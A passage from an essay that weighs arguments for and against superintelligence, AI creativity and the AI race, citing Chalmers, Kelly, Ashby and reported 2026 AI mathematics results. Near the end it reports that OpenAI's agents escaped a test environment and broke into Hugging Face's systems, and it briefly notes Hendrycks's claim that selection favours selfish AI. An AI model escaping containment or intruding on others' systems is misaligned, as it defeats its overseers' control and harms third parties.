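McDermott doubts that superintelligence is possible, but he gives a more general reason to expect that something could be more intelligent than humans. He grants that it would be surprising if the least intelligence needed for civilisation were also the most that anything could have. We are probably close to that minimum, because humans built cities within a few hundred thousand years of appearing, which is very soon by evolutionary standards. Chalmers thinks it would be just as surprising if the "meanderings of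 evolution" had come near the maximum.

### Extendible methods

Room above human level is no use without a way to get there. Chalmers's extension premise is that human-level AI will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and Chalmers supports it with an argument about methods:

1. If there is AI, an extendible method will produce it.
2. If an extendible method produces it, we will soon be able to extend the method.
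3. Extending the method will yield AI+.

An *extendible method* is one that people can easily improve, so that it yields more intelligent systems. Chalmers thinks steps 2 and 3 follow from this definition, which leaves only step 1 to defend.

Reproduction, the usual way to make a human-level intelligence, fails the test because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, also fails, because once the simulation is accurate, extra accuracy only makes it more like the original. Emulation could still help indirectly, since people could run the simulated brains on faster hardware or experiment on them. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are more promising, because programmers can improve almost any program, and they can usually improve a learning or evolutionary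 algorithm or run it for longer.

Step 3 doesn't quite follow from the definition. Chalmers counts a system as AI if it equals an average human, but as AI+ only if it exceeds the most intelligent human. A method could produce systems a little better than average and then stop improving them. When McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit, Chalmers replied that "small finite extendibility is enough", but that is true only if the method can cover the whole range from average people to the best. Chess programs took about two decades to go from good amateur level to beating the world champion, which fits the decades Chalmers allows. The gap is also smaller if human-level AI has to match people in virtually all domains, because such a system would already have the skills of many experts.

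Chalmers wrote before anyone knew which method would make the most progress. Machine learning has, and it passes his test, at least in fields where a computer can check the answers.

Chalmers thinks human intelligence is unlikely to be a peak that no small change could improve on, because minds can vary in so many ways that at least one kind of change would probably improve them. He also argues that designers, unlike evolution, can jump to a distant design. The logician Selmer Bringsjord objects that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that solves problems beyond all ordinary computers, so AI can never rise to superintelligence. Chalmers answers that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class, in which case intelligence can increase enormously without leaving that class.

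### Machines as the next stage of evolution

Some writers reach the same conclusion without looking at methods, because they see a trend towards greater intelligence in evolution and expect machines to continue it. According to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), people began applying Darwin's ideas to technology almost as soon as *The Origin of Species* came out. In June 1863 the English author Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, published a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines* in the Christchurch newspaper The Press. Butler traced a line of descent from the lever to the machinery of the steamship *Great Eastern*, and was struck by how much faster machines had advanced than animals. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" and that people would one day be the inferior race. He ended the letter by calling for every machine to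 be destroyed, so it is hard to tell how serious he was.

Butler noticed that people shape machines by choosing the useful ones, much as natural selection shapes animals. This weakens his conclusion, because people could keep choosing useful machines without ever choosing any that rule them. He needed to show that independence makes machines useful, and he came close when he wrote that people were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves.

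Moravec's *Mind Children* takes its title from the idea that intelligent machines will be our descendants, inheriting our culture without our genes. The inventor Ray Kurzweil turned the trend into a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that technology continues biological evolution and that progress speeds up exponentially. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his forecasts that AI will do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it. Kurzweil thinks his law makes this inevitable. By late 2026 the forecast for 2029 no longer looked outlandish, but even if it proves accurate, that won't show that the trend is a law. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives a good example of a trend that didn't continue. World population once grew so fast that a famous 1960 model predicted it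 would reach infinity in 2026. The actual figure is a little over 8 billion, and growth is slowing.

Biologists have a more basic objection, that evolution has no ladder for machines to climb. The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes this objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website, The Technium. The ancestors of every living species have reproduced successfully for some three billion years, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a human. Kelly prefers a chart by the biologist David Hillis in which species branch outwards from the centre of a disk and all the living ones lie on the rim. Most lineages show no tendency towards intelligence. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained why the most complex organisms still became more complex over time. Life began about as simple as it could be, so random change could extend its range only towards greater complexity.

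This objection is a good answer to Butler and Kurzweil. If nothing drives evolution towards intelligence, there is no such trend for machines to continue. But the argument from extendible methods doesn't depend on a trend, so the objection doesn't affect it. "Equally evolved" also means only that two species have been evolving for the same length of time, not that they are equally intelligent.

Hendrycks has a version of the argument that doesn't need a trend in biology either. Natural selection operates wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread, and he argues that AI systems will meet these conditions. He expects companies and armies to adopt the most effective agents to keep up with their rivals, and less successful developers to copy the better designs. He says several generations could in principle pass within minutes, though training one of the largest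 models takes months. Hendrycks uses this mainly to argue that selection will favour selfish AI systems, and mostly takes it for granted that AI will surpass people. Competition gives people a reason to build such systems, but doesn't show that they can. The systems that spread best may also be cheap ones that are good enough.

Competition makes people less likely to choose to stop. Chalmers considers a lack of motivation the most likely obstacle to superintelligence. When he discussed this at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent AI from being developed, because another country might then develop it first.

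### Many kinds of intelligence

Kelly also argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. Kelly expects a great variety of artificial minds, each better than us at some things but none better at everything, because, as a rule of engineering, a device that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialised one. After two centuries of industry, machines can outrun and outlift people, yet no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

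*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that it isn't, but points out that humans far outclass chimpanzees anyway. The comparison needs no common scale because people are better at nearly everything. People decide what happens to a forest even though the squirrels in it are better with acorns.

Kelly's engineering rule is a more serious objection, because it would prevent a machine from leading on most dimensions at once. But the rule compares general machines with specialised ones, and a machine only has to beat people, who are generalists too. With far more energy and memory than a brain, a general machine could be worse than the best specialised program at every task and still better than any human. It could also run those programs when it needed them. Kelly's description fits current systems, which are still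 uneven, better than it supports a permanent limit.

Kelly also argues that intelligence must have a maximum because no physical quantity is infinite, and he asks why that maximum couldn't be us. It could be, but a finite limit can also be far above the human level. Speed has a limit, for example, and light travels more than 20 million times as fast as the fastest sprinter. Kelly concedes that he could be wrong and that the chance of some kind of superhuman AI is greater than zero.

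### Miles's two ceilings

James Miles, who writes about evolutionary theory, gives a biological reason to think that human intelligence is at the maximum. In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (Philosophy Now, 2024), he argues that natural intelligence has two ceilings. The lower one comes from living in groups. Clever primates are good at cheating, and small groups can control cheating more easily, so cleverer species tend to live in smaller groups. Baboons usually live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, and chimpanzees rarely in groups of more than a hundred. But writing, scholarship and advanced thought require far more individuals to divide up the work, so apes can't reach them just by getting gradually cleverer. Humans broke through this ceiling in one very rare transition, connected with language, that allowed huge numbers of unrelated people to cooperate.

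The ceiling on intelligence results from the same transition. Miles thinks that once culture rather than genes holds groups together, natural selection has nothing left to act on and stops making anyone smarter. He therefore expects intelligent aliens to have an average IQ of about 100, like us.

His last step is the weak one, because natural selection continues as long as inherited differences affect how many children people have, and culture can create new pressures. After people began keeping cattle, for example, genes for digesting milk in adulthood spread through several populations. Even if culture did stop selection for intelligence, it could do so at a different level of intelligence on each planet.

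Whether Miles is right hardly matters for machines. Selection stops at the upper ceiling even though brains could still improve, and engineers can go on selecting. Miles limits his conclusion to what the universe can produce naturally, and his worry about AI is that it will lack compassion. If anything, his account is a reason to expect that intelligence can exceed ours, since it implies that intelligence stopped increasing soon after it was sufficient for culture.

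### Exceeding humans and exploding

That machines will exceed people is one claim. That they will then improve themselves faster and faster, as Good predicted, is another, and it needs much stronger assumptions. Chalmers bases it on the *proportionality thesis*: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that each generation of machines designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But suppose instead that the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on. Then the total gain is

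$$1.10 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times \dots \approx 1.21$$

and the machines never get more than about 21 percent above their starting point. If they started at the level of the best humans, they would exceed humans without any explosion.

Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is that Turing, who was somewhat better at design than an average person, could design a computer, while an average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but could not have designed a computer. These criticisms seem right. A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences showed the gap in the argument more clearly with a parody. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching,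 so a superteacher could train still better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers concedes that a pupil of a 10 percent better teacher may not become a 10 percent better teacher, and the same doubt applies to machines until someone measures the effect.

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but objects to the claim that its intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate. He first argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He then argues that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold.

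Bottlenecks are another problem. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Chips also face physical limits, since the transistors in the best ones are only about ten times as wide as an atom and chips overheat if they use too much power. Intelligence also grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computation brought only linear gains in performance.

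The evidence about performance is weaker than it looks because the result depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten, and a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in those odds. More importantly, linear gains in rating were enough to take chess and Go programs past every human player.

The same is true of most of Thorstad's objections. He says himself that the growing difficulty of research may not be a severe obstacle to going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Physical limits could stop machines below human level, but the human brain runs on 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence at that power.

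The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a more detailed case for an explosion in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He divides the effort that goes into improving a system by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance. If effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence *I*, and difficulty falls in proportion to it, then for some constant *k*

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{kI}{1/I} = kI^2$$

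Under this equation, intelligence becomes infinite after a finite time. In Bostrom's example this takes 18 months, with a thousandfold increase by 17.9 months. His evidence for falling difficulty is the steady doubling described by Moore's law, which he attributes to roughly constant effort. Thorstad (2022), in an earlier version of his paper, answers that effort rose eighteenfold, which means that difficulty was increasing. If difficulty rose in proportion to *I*, the two would cancel and intelligence would grow at a steady rate. Machines would still pass human level unless something else stopped them, but there would be no explosion.

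Kelly's charge of "thinkism" also concerns speed. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and biologists have to wait for cells to grow. Kelly thinks inventing better minds takes experiments as well as thought. Experiments on AI can run faster than cells grow, but they still take computers and time. When Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil replied that it improves one level at a time and that each level takes exponentially more computation and complexity, which is close to what Thorstad argues.

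The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* that if Chalmers's reasoning were right, superintelligence would already exist and we would be doomed. Chalmers explains that the objection draws on Bostrom's idea that superintelligent beings could create so many simulated people that we are probably simulated ourselves. Our creators would then be likely to destroy us before we built a superintelligence that threatened them. Chalmers replies that they would probably run millions of simulations at once, leave them going overnight and look only at the statistics. Unobserved simulations would pose little danger to them, so they would have little reason to destroy ours.

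Prinz and Chalmers are both guessing how beings nobody has met would behave. But Prinz's scenario can't show that superintelligence is impossible, because it requires superintelligent creators. At most, it would give us a reason to expect a catastrophe before we build superintelligence. That is consistent with Chalmers's claim, which is only that superintelligence will arrive absent defeaters. The scenario also gives us no reason to doubt that we could build machines slightly better than people, because they would hardly threaten such creators.

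Superintelligence doesn't require an intelligence explosion, either. People improved aeroplanes for decades without the planes designing their own successors, and they could improve AI the same way, through ordinary research that gets slower and more expensive over time. Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt the assumptions needed for a thousandfold increase in 18 months, but growth of less than 5 percent a year would be enough for a hundredfold increase over a century.

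## Human curiosity and the transfer of creativity to machines

Ordinary research continues only as long as people want to do it. The creativity-transfer argument is that they will keep wanting to because humans are curious, and that sooner or later this curiosity will lead them to try to build a machine that creates, which will outdo them. Unlike Good's and Chalmers's arguments, this one has no standard text, but different people have stated each part of it.

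1. People are curious enough to try. In 2015, The New Yorker quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on why he kept working on AI although he expected governments to misuse it: "the prospect of discovery is too sweet."
2. People can give a machine creativity. Elkhova and Kudryashev (2017), in *The Creative Ability of Artificial Intelligence*, found no insurmountable obstacle in principle to AI competing with people at creative work.
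3. A creative machine isn't limited to what its maker can do. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, wrote that problem-solving systems of the kind he described "are not bounded by the powers of their designers".
4. So the machine will outdo its maker. Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the first three steps. Children aren't limited to their parents' height, but plenty end up shorter. The machine would need some means of surpassing its maker, such as the continued improvement that Chalmers's extension premise describes. Its superiority could also be only local, since a machine could compose better music than its programmer and be worse at everything else.

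### Lovelace's objection

The oldest objection to giving machines creativity is Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine could originate nothing. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, though he admitted that many of the surprises came from his own careless calculations. More seriously, he argued that the objection rests on the false assumption that a mind that learns a fact immediately learns all its consequences. Working out those consequences can produce something new. The rules of Go, for example, fit on a page, but people played the game for more than two thousand years without noticing some of the moves that computers later found.

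Turing also described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. Given any sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the next one. So a machine can follow its instructions exactly and still do something nobody foresaw. But unpredictability isn't enough for creativity, since a die is unpredictable too.

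The philosopher Margaret Boden, who wrote *The Creative Mind* (1990), required a creative idea to be new, surprising and valuable. An idea may be new only to the person who has it, or new in all of history. Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity:

- *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as a poetic image does.
- *Exploratory* creativity works within an accepted set of rules and finds things there that nobody had seen, such as a new chess opening.
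- *Transformational* creativity changes the rules, so that people can think things that were impossible before. Geometers did this when they dropped Euclid's axiom about parallel lines.

Computers could combine existing ideas early on. Elkhova and Kudryashev describe Iamus, a system at the University of Málaga that composed music in its own style, and the London Symphony Orchestra recorded its music in 2012. Boden saw no reason in principle why computers couldn't achieve all three kinds of creativity, but she expected judging ideas to be harder to automate than producing them.

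Huimin Lin, the computer scientist who chaired the Chinese panel that Zhao recorded in 2022, denied that machines could be creative. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, was based on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Lin argued that this did not hold for creativity, because anything people can describe precisely is mechanical and creative behaviour is not mechanical.

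Lin may be right that nobody can write down rules for having a good idea, but engineers can train a system to do things they can't describe. The same reply applies to Landgrebe and Smith's objection. In a related argument, Turing agreed that no list of rules could cover what a person should do in every situation, such as when a traffic light shows red and green together, but he pointed out that laws could still govern what the person's body does.

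Lin also appealed to a theorem that no computer can turn every possible set of requirements into a program that meets them, and concluded that only humans can write programs. The theorem is correct, but human programmers can't meet every possible set of requirements either, unless their minds can do more than compute, as Lucas and Penrose believed. Lin's conclusion has also turned out to be false. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

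### Curiosity as a reward

Programmers have even given machines a simple form of curiosity. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward, which in a video game is usually the score. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a program for what it learned about its surroundings. In a version that Pathak and colleagues published in 2017, the reward at each moment is

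$$r_t = \lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here *s* with the subscript *t*+1 is what the program observes next, φ is a summary of that observation as a list of numbers, and φ with a hat is the summary the program predicted. The reward is the size of the prediction error. The program gets a large reward in an unfamiliar room at first, but the reward shrinks as it learns to predict what is there, and it then does better by going somewhere else.

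Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested curiosity-driven learning in 54 games and simulated environments. They gave the programs no score, only a reward for prediction errors. Many still played well, and one got through 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. Dying sends a player back to the start, which the program can already predict, so a curious program learns to stay alive. When two curious programs played Pong against each other, they learned to keep the rally going instead of trying to win. The good scores are partly due to human designers, who build games so that players see new things as they progress.

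The method has a well-known failure. If a maze contains a television that shows random pictures, the program can never learn to predict the next one, so its error stays high and it can earn a steady reward by watching. When Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and let the program change the channel, the program took far longer to learn to reach the goal.

Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward the fall in the error, since a program learns nothing from a random picture. Burda and several of the same colleagues took another approach, called random network distillation. Instead of predicting the next picture, their program predicted the output of a fixed, randomly chosen network for the current picture. That output is always the same for the same picture, so chance events don't keep the error high in the same way. They combined a bonus for this error with the ordinary score in Montezuma's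 Revenge, a game in which a player has to do many things correctly before scoring. The program averaged about 8,000 points, against about 4,700 for an average human, and sometimes found all 24 rooms of the first level.

This is a limited kind of curiosity. People want to know things they expect to matter, and the algorithm has no measure of that. But Lin's argument seemed to require programmers to specify in advance what the program would discover, and they didn't have to.

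### How a machine can outplay its designer

*To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (Scientific American, February 1950) accepted that a chess machine might defeat the person who programmed it. The programs of the time were far from doing so. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the computer Turing had available couldn't run his chess program, so he carried out its instructions by hand, taking about half an hour per move. The program looked ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula its programmers had written, so it relied on their judgment even though it could calculate more thoroughly than they could.

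Ashby argued in his 1952 paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* that a machine can do so, provided that it can use information from its own experience. The finished machine then contains more design than its designer put in, because the environment supplied the rest.

Ashby explained how this is possible in his 1956 essay. He supposed that medieval engineers often said no machine could put out more work than a man put in. Yet a stoker can drive a whole factory, because burning coal releases far more energy than shovelling it takes. Ashby thought that people could amplify intelligence in the same way, since he took intelligence to consist mainly of selection. Possible answers are easy to produce, and the hard part is picking out the correct one. He calculated, for example, that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out any given short equation, in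 a suitable code, more than a hundred thousand times a second.

Selection can happen in two stages. Suppose that you know two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decide to ring Green. You have chosen one of two, which is one bit of selection. Your secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is

$$\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6\ \text{bits}$$

Your one bit has led to a selection of 15.6 bits. The example shows that a small choice can set off a larger one, but looking up a number takes little intelligence, so bits of selection are a poor measure of intelligence. You also decided what would count as the right number. Similarly, Ashby's designer has to specify what counts as a solution, even though the machine finds it.

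A few years later, Arthur Samuel of IBM built a working example. He reported in 1959 that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of practice, to play draughts better than the person who wrote the program.

AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go without human games, is a much stronger case. Its training repeats a cycle:

1. A neural network looks at the board and gives each possible move *a* a probability *p*(*a*). It also gives a number *v*, its estimate of who will win.
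2. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 possible continuations, guided by the network. This produces a better set of probabilities, π(*a*).
3. The program plays the game to the end against itself, and the rules determine the result *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

The first part of the formula penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. The second penalises the network when its move choices differ from the moves that looked best after searching. The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats. The first games were almost random. After three days and 4.9 million games, the program won 100–0 against the earlier version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

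DeepMind's researchers also trained a network of the same design on the games of human experts. It was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting what an expert would play, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. This is good evidence that a machine can surpass its makers, since the researchers supplied the rules and training procedure but could not have supplied the moves. The neuroscientist Yong Gu, another member of the Chinese panel, noted that Go professionals now learn from such programs.

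Lin replied that the method works for very few problems. A Go board has 361 points and up to 3³⁶¹ configurations, far too many to search, but a home computer can count the points at the end of a game and determine who won. Ashby's argument does depend on such a test. Without one, the designer has to judge the results, and the designer's errors get into the machine.

### Comparing human and machine ideas

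Research ideas have no quick test, so experimenters have asked experts to rate them. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited more than a hundred researchers who work on language processing. Forty-nine of them each wrote a research idea, and a system based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. Another model put all the ideas into the same style so that the prose wouldn't reveal the source. Seventy-nine researchers rated the ideas blind. On a ten-point scale for novelty, the human ideas averaged 4.84 and the machine's averaged 5.64. When one of the experimenters picked the best of the machine's ideas by hand, their average novelty score was 5.81.

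The machine worked much as Ashby had recommended. It produced 4,000 candidate ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and a ranking program chose among them. The people had less chance to select. Most thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43 percent of their own ideas.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out the ideas. Each researcher received a random idea from either a human or the machine, spent more than a hundred hours on it and wrote a short paper. Blind reviewers then rated the papers. Scores fell significantly more for the machine's ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness, and on many measures the human ideas finished slightly ahead. So part of the machine's advantage in the first experiment came from ideas that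 looked better on paper than they proved in practice. This is consistent with Boden's view that judging ideas is harder to automate than producing them.

Other experiments measure creativity more narrowly. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared several models with 100,000 people on a test that involves listing ten words as different in meaning as possible. The best model scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the people averaged higher than any model, and the top tenth did better still. Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers of very short stories access to ideas from a language model. Readers found these writers' stories more creative, but the stories were also more similar to one another. If a society relied on one model, its writing could therefore become less varied even as each writer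 improved.

All these experiments used models well behind the best of late 2026, so they are better evidence of where machine creativity was weak than of how weak it still is.

### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics has a better test than expert ratings, because a computer can check a proof written in a language such as Lean. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that certain points where a function equals zero all lie on one line, which would mean that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be. By 2026 mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of those points are on the line.

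Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude that summer to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself. Two developed the main ideas, 13 contributed suggestions, 30 looked for new ideas but found none, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they raised the proportion to 67.2 percent by combining recent work by four mathematicians with a paper from 2000. In Boden's terms, this was largely combinational creativity. Claude made the mathematical choices, and Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going".

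The proof of the full hypothesis in November was more of a partnership. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had wanted to solve the problem since childhood and worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, which used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* adds that Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps, but isn't yet an expert on them and warned that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense".

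Outsiders can't tell exactly how the work was divided between Alpöge and Claude, because Alpöge hasn't published his prompts or said how much computation he used. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that when Alpöge asked Claude to put the proof into words, it produced 250,000 pages that he called unreadable. The proof in Lean is correct, but Claude did badly at the separate task of explaining it to mathematicians.

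People had less to do with the proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, they are

$$\text{determinant} = ad - bc, \qquad \text{permanent} = ad + bc$$

Larger tables have many more terms, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for one with 20 rows. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps at that size. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, so that the number of additions and multiplications it needs eventually outgrows every fixed power of the table's size. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof. kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* notes that Anthropic's paper, about 70 pages long with some 73,000 lines of Lean,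 names Claude as its only author.

These results settle the third step of the argument for mathematics. The engineers who built Claude could not have proved either theorem, and Lean provided an objective check on the proofs, as counting points does for a game of Go. The results may also include some transformational creativity. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many of the autumn's results in computer science share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with more than two dimensions. If that framework proves useful elsewhere, AI will also have given mathematicians a new method.

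Demis Hassabis has proposed a test of transformational creativity in physics, which The Free Press Journal described in October 2026. Engineers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The cutoff is a good choice because the relevant ideas and observations were available by then, but nobody had yet seen that they belonged together. Einstein already had the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory.

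Success would be impressive, though the prompt could give away the main idea, for example by asking for a theory in which matter curves space. A failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models are trained on, and a system might fail simply from too little training data.

### Needs, and the choice of a question

Some critics think creativity requires more than producing new and valuable things. The psychologist Xiaolan Fu told the Chinese panel that people and animals need the ability to gain and use knowledge to stay alive, while computers have no such desire and just follow instructions. The Russian philosopher Ilya Kachay (2025) makes a similar argument about art in *Псевдотворчество псевдоинтеллекта* ("The pseudo-creativity of a pseudo-intellect"). He writes that a neural network works on tasks that people set, not from its own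 will, motives or needs, so it doesn't really create.

A person's needs may explain why they start a piece of work and why it matters to them, but they don't determine how good the result is. AlphaGo Zero had nothing at stake in its games and still found better moves than people whose careers depended on Go. Kachay himself grants that the output of neural networks is in many cases partly better than that of people. If "creativity" requires a life with needs, the creativity-transfer argument is misnamed, but that doesn't refute its prediction, which is about performance.

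Another reply is that the real creative act is choosing the question. Riemann and Valiant posed the problems, and people told the machines to work on them. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, the computer scientist Ramamohan Paturi maintains that people can still shape the frontier of research. He spoke after OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about hard problems that he and Russell Impagliazzo had proposed about 25 years earlier. Impagliazzo was less confident. He expects AI to do most of the solving while people verify and explain the results, and he expects the next year's models to take over some of that work too.

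Machines might be slower to learn to choose questions than to prove theorems, because the value of a question is harder to check. Checking a proof shows whether it is right, but mathematicians needed decades to find out how fruitful Riemann's question was. Training a machine to judge questions would mean waiting to see how fruitful they were or relying on human opinion. On the other hand, choosing the Riemann hypothesis contributed little to its proof, since it had been on every list of great problems for over a century. And Claude got its result in August by changing the question it had received to one it could answer, which is a small part of what a good researcher does.

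Choosing and solving are also hard to separate. In 2025 the mathematician Johannes Schmitt published a paper that labelled every paragraph as human or AI, with links to the prompts. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* raises the question of who should get credit for writing the prompt, or for selecting and correcting the output. Under Ashby's account, these are also acts of selection, and the person who started the machines gets less of the credit as the machines take over more of the selecting.

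### Whether curiosity decides what people build

People can decide not to act on their curiosity. In 2018 Chinese researchers announced that they had cloned monkeys with the technique that produced Dolly the sheep. Plenty of biologists must be curious whether it would work in people, but nobody has credibly reported cloning a human. Many countries ban the attempt, and most scientists think it would be wrong.

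Two members of the Chinese panel wanted AI researchers to show similar restraint. Zhi-Hua Zhou wanted to build helpful tools and saw no need to create intelligent organisms that might disobey or replace people. Tieniu Tan thought that an AI with all of human intelligence was neither possible nor necessary, and advised against making it a major direction of research. Both men had spent their careers on AI, so they were almost certainly curious about it. But the argument from curiosity requires only a few well-funded groups to be willing, and by 2026 several companies were openly trying to build what Tan had advised against.

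On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. The limits would rise over time, and a company could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, so if they mean it, they do not regard superintelligence as inevitable.

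Competition is a stronger reason to expect that people will go ahead. Suppose each of two companies most wants to race while its rival slows down, and least wants to slow down alone. Between these, it prefers both slowing down to both racing. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so both race, although each would prefer that both slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the headline of the Axios article. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that employees of the leading companies asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown. According to The Decoder's summary of a statement signed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down on its own.

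Curiosity doesn't create that trap. Someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can wait for somebody else to prove it, but a company that wants to be first can't. Rivalry affected even the mathematics of 2026. At the end of August, a cryptic message from Alpöge led people at OpenAI to think that Anthropic had solved one of the prize problems. The next day OpenAI set a powerful model to work on a group of problems, using millions of dollars' worth of computation, and a week later it announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In November, Anthropic published its proof of VP ≠ VNP about six hours before OpenAI did, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. Mathematicians had been curious about both problems for decades, but competition led the companies to spend so much and move so quickly.

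Competition is a more plausible basis than curiosity for the first step of the argument, but it is also easier to change. Nobody can negotiate an agreement with everyone who is curious, but the AI race involves a small number of companies and governments, which can make agreements or pause on their own when something frightens them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its development of new models after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A lasting limit would be harder to achieve, because each company would need a way to check that its rivals were complying.

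## The principle that enough quantity becomes a new quality

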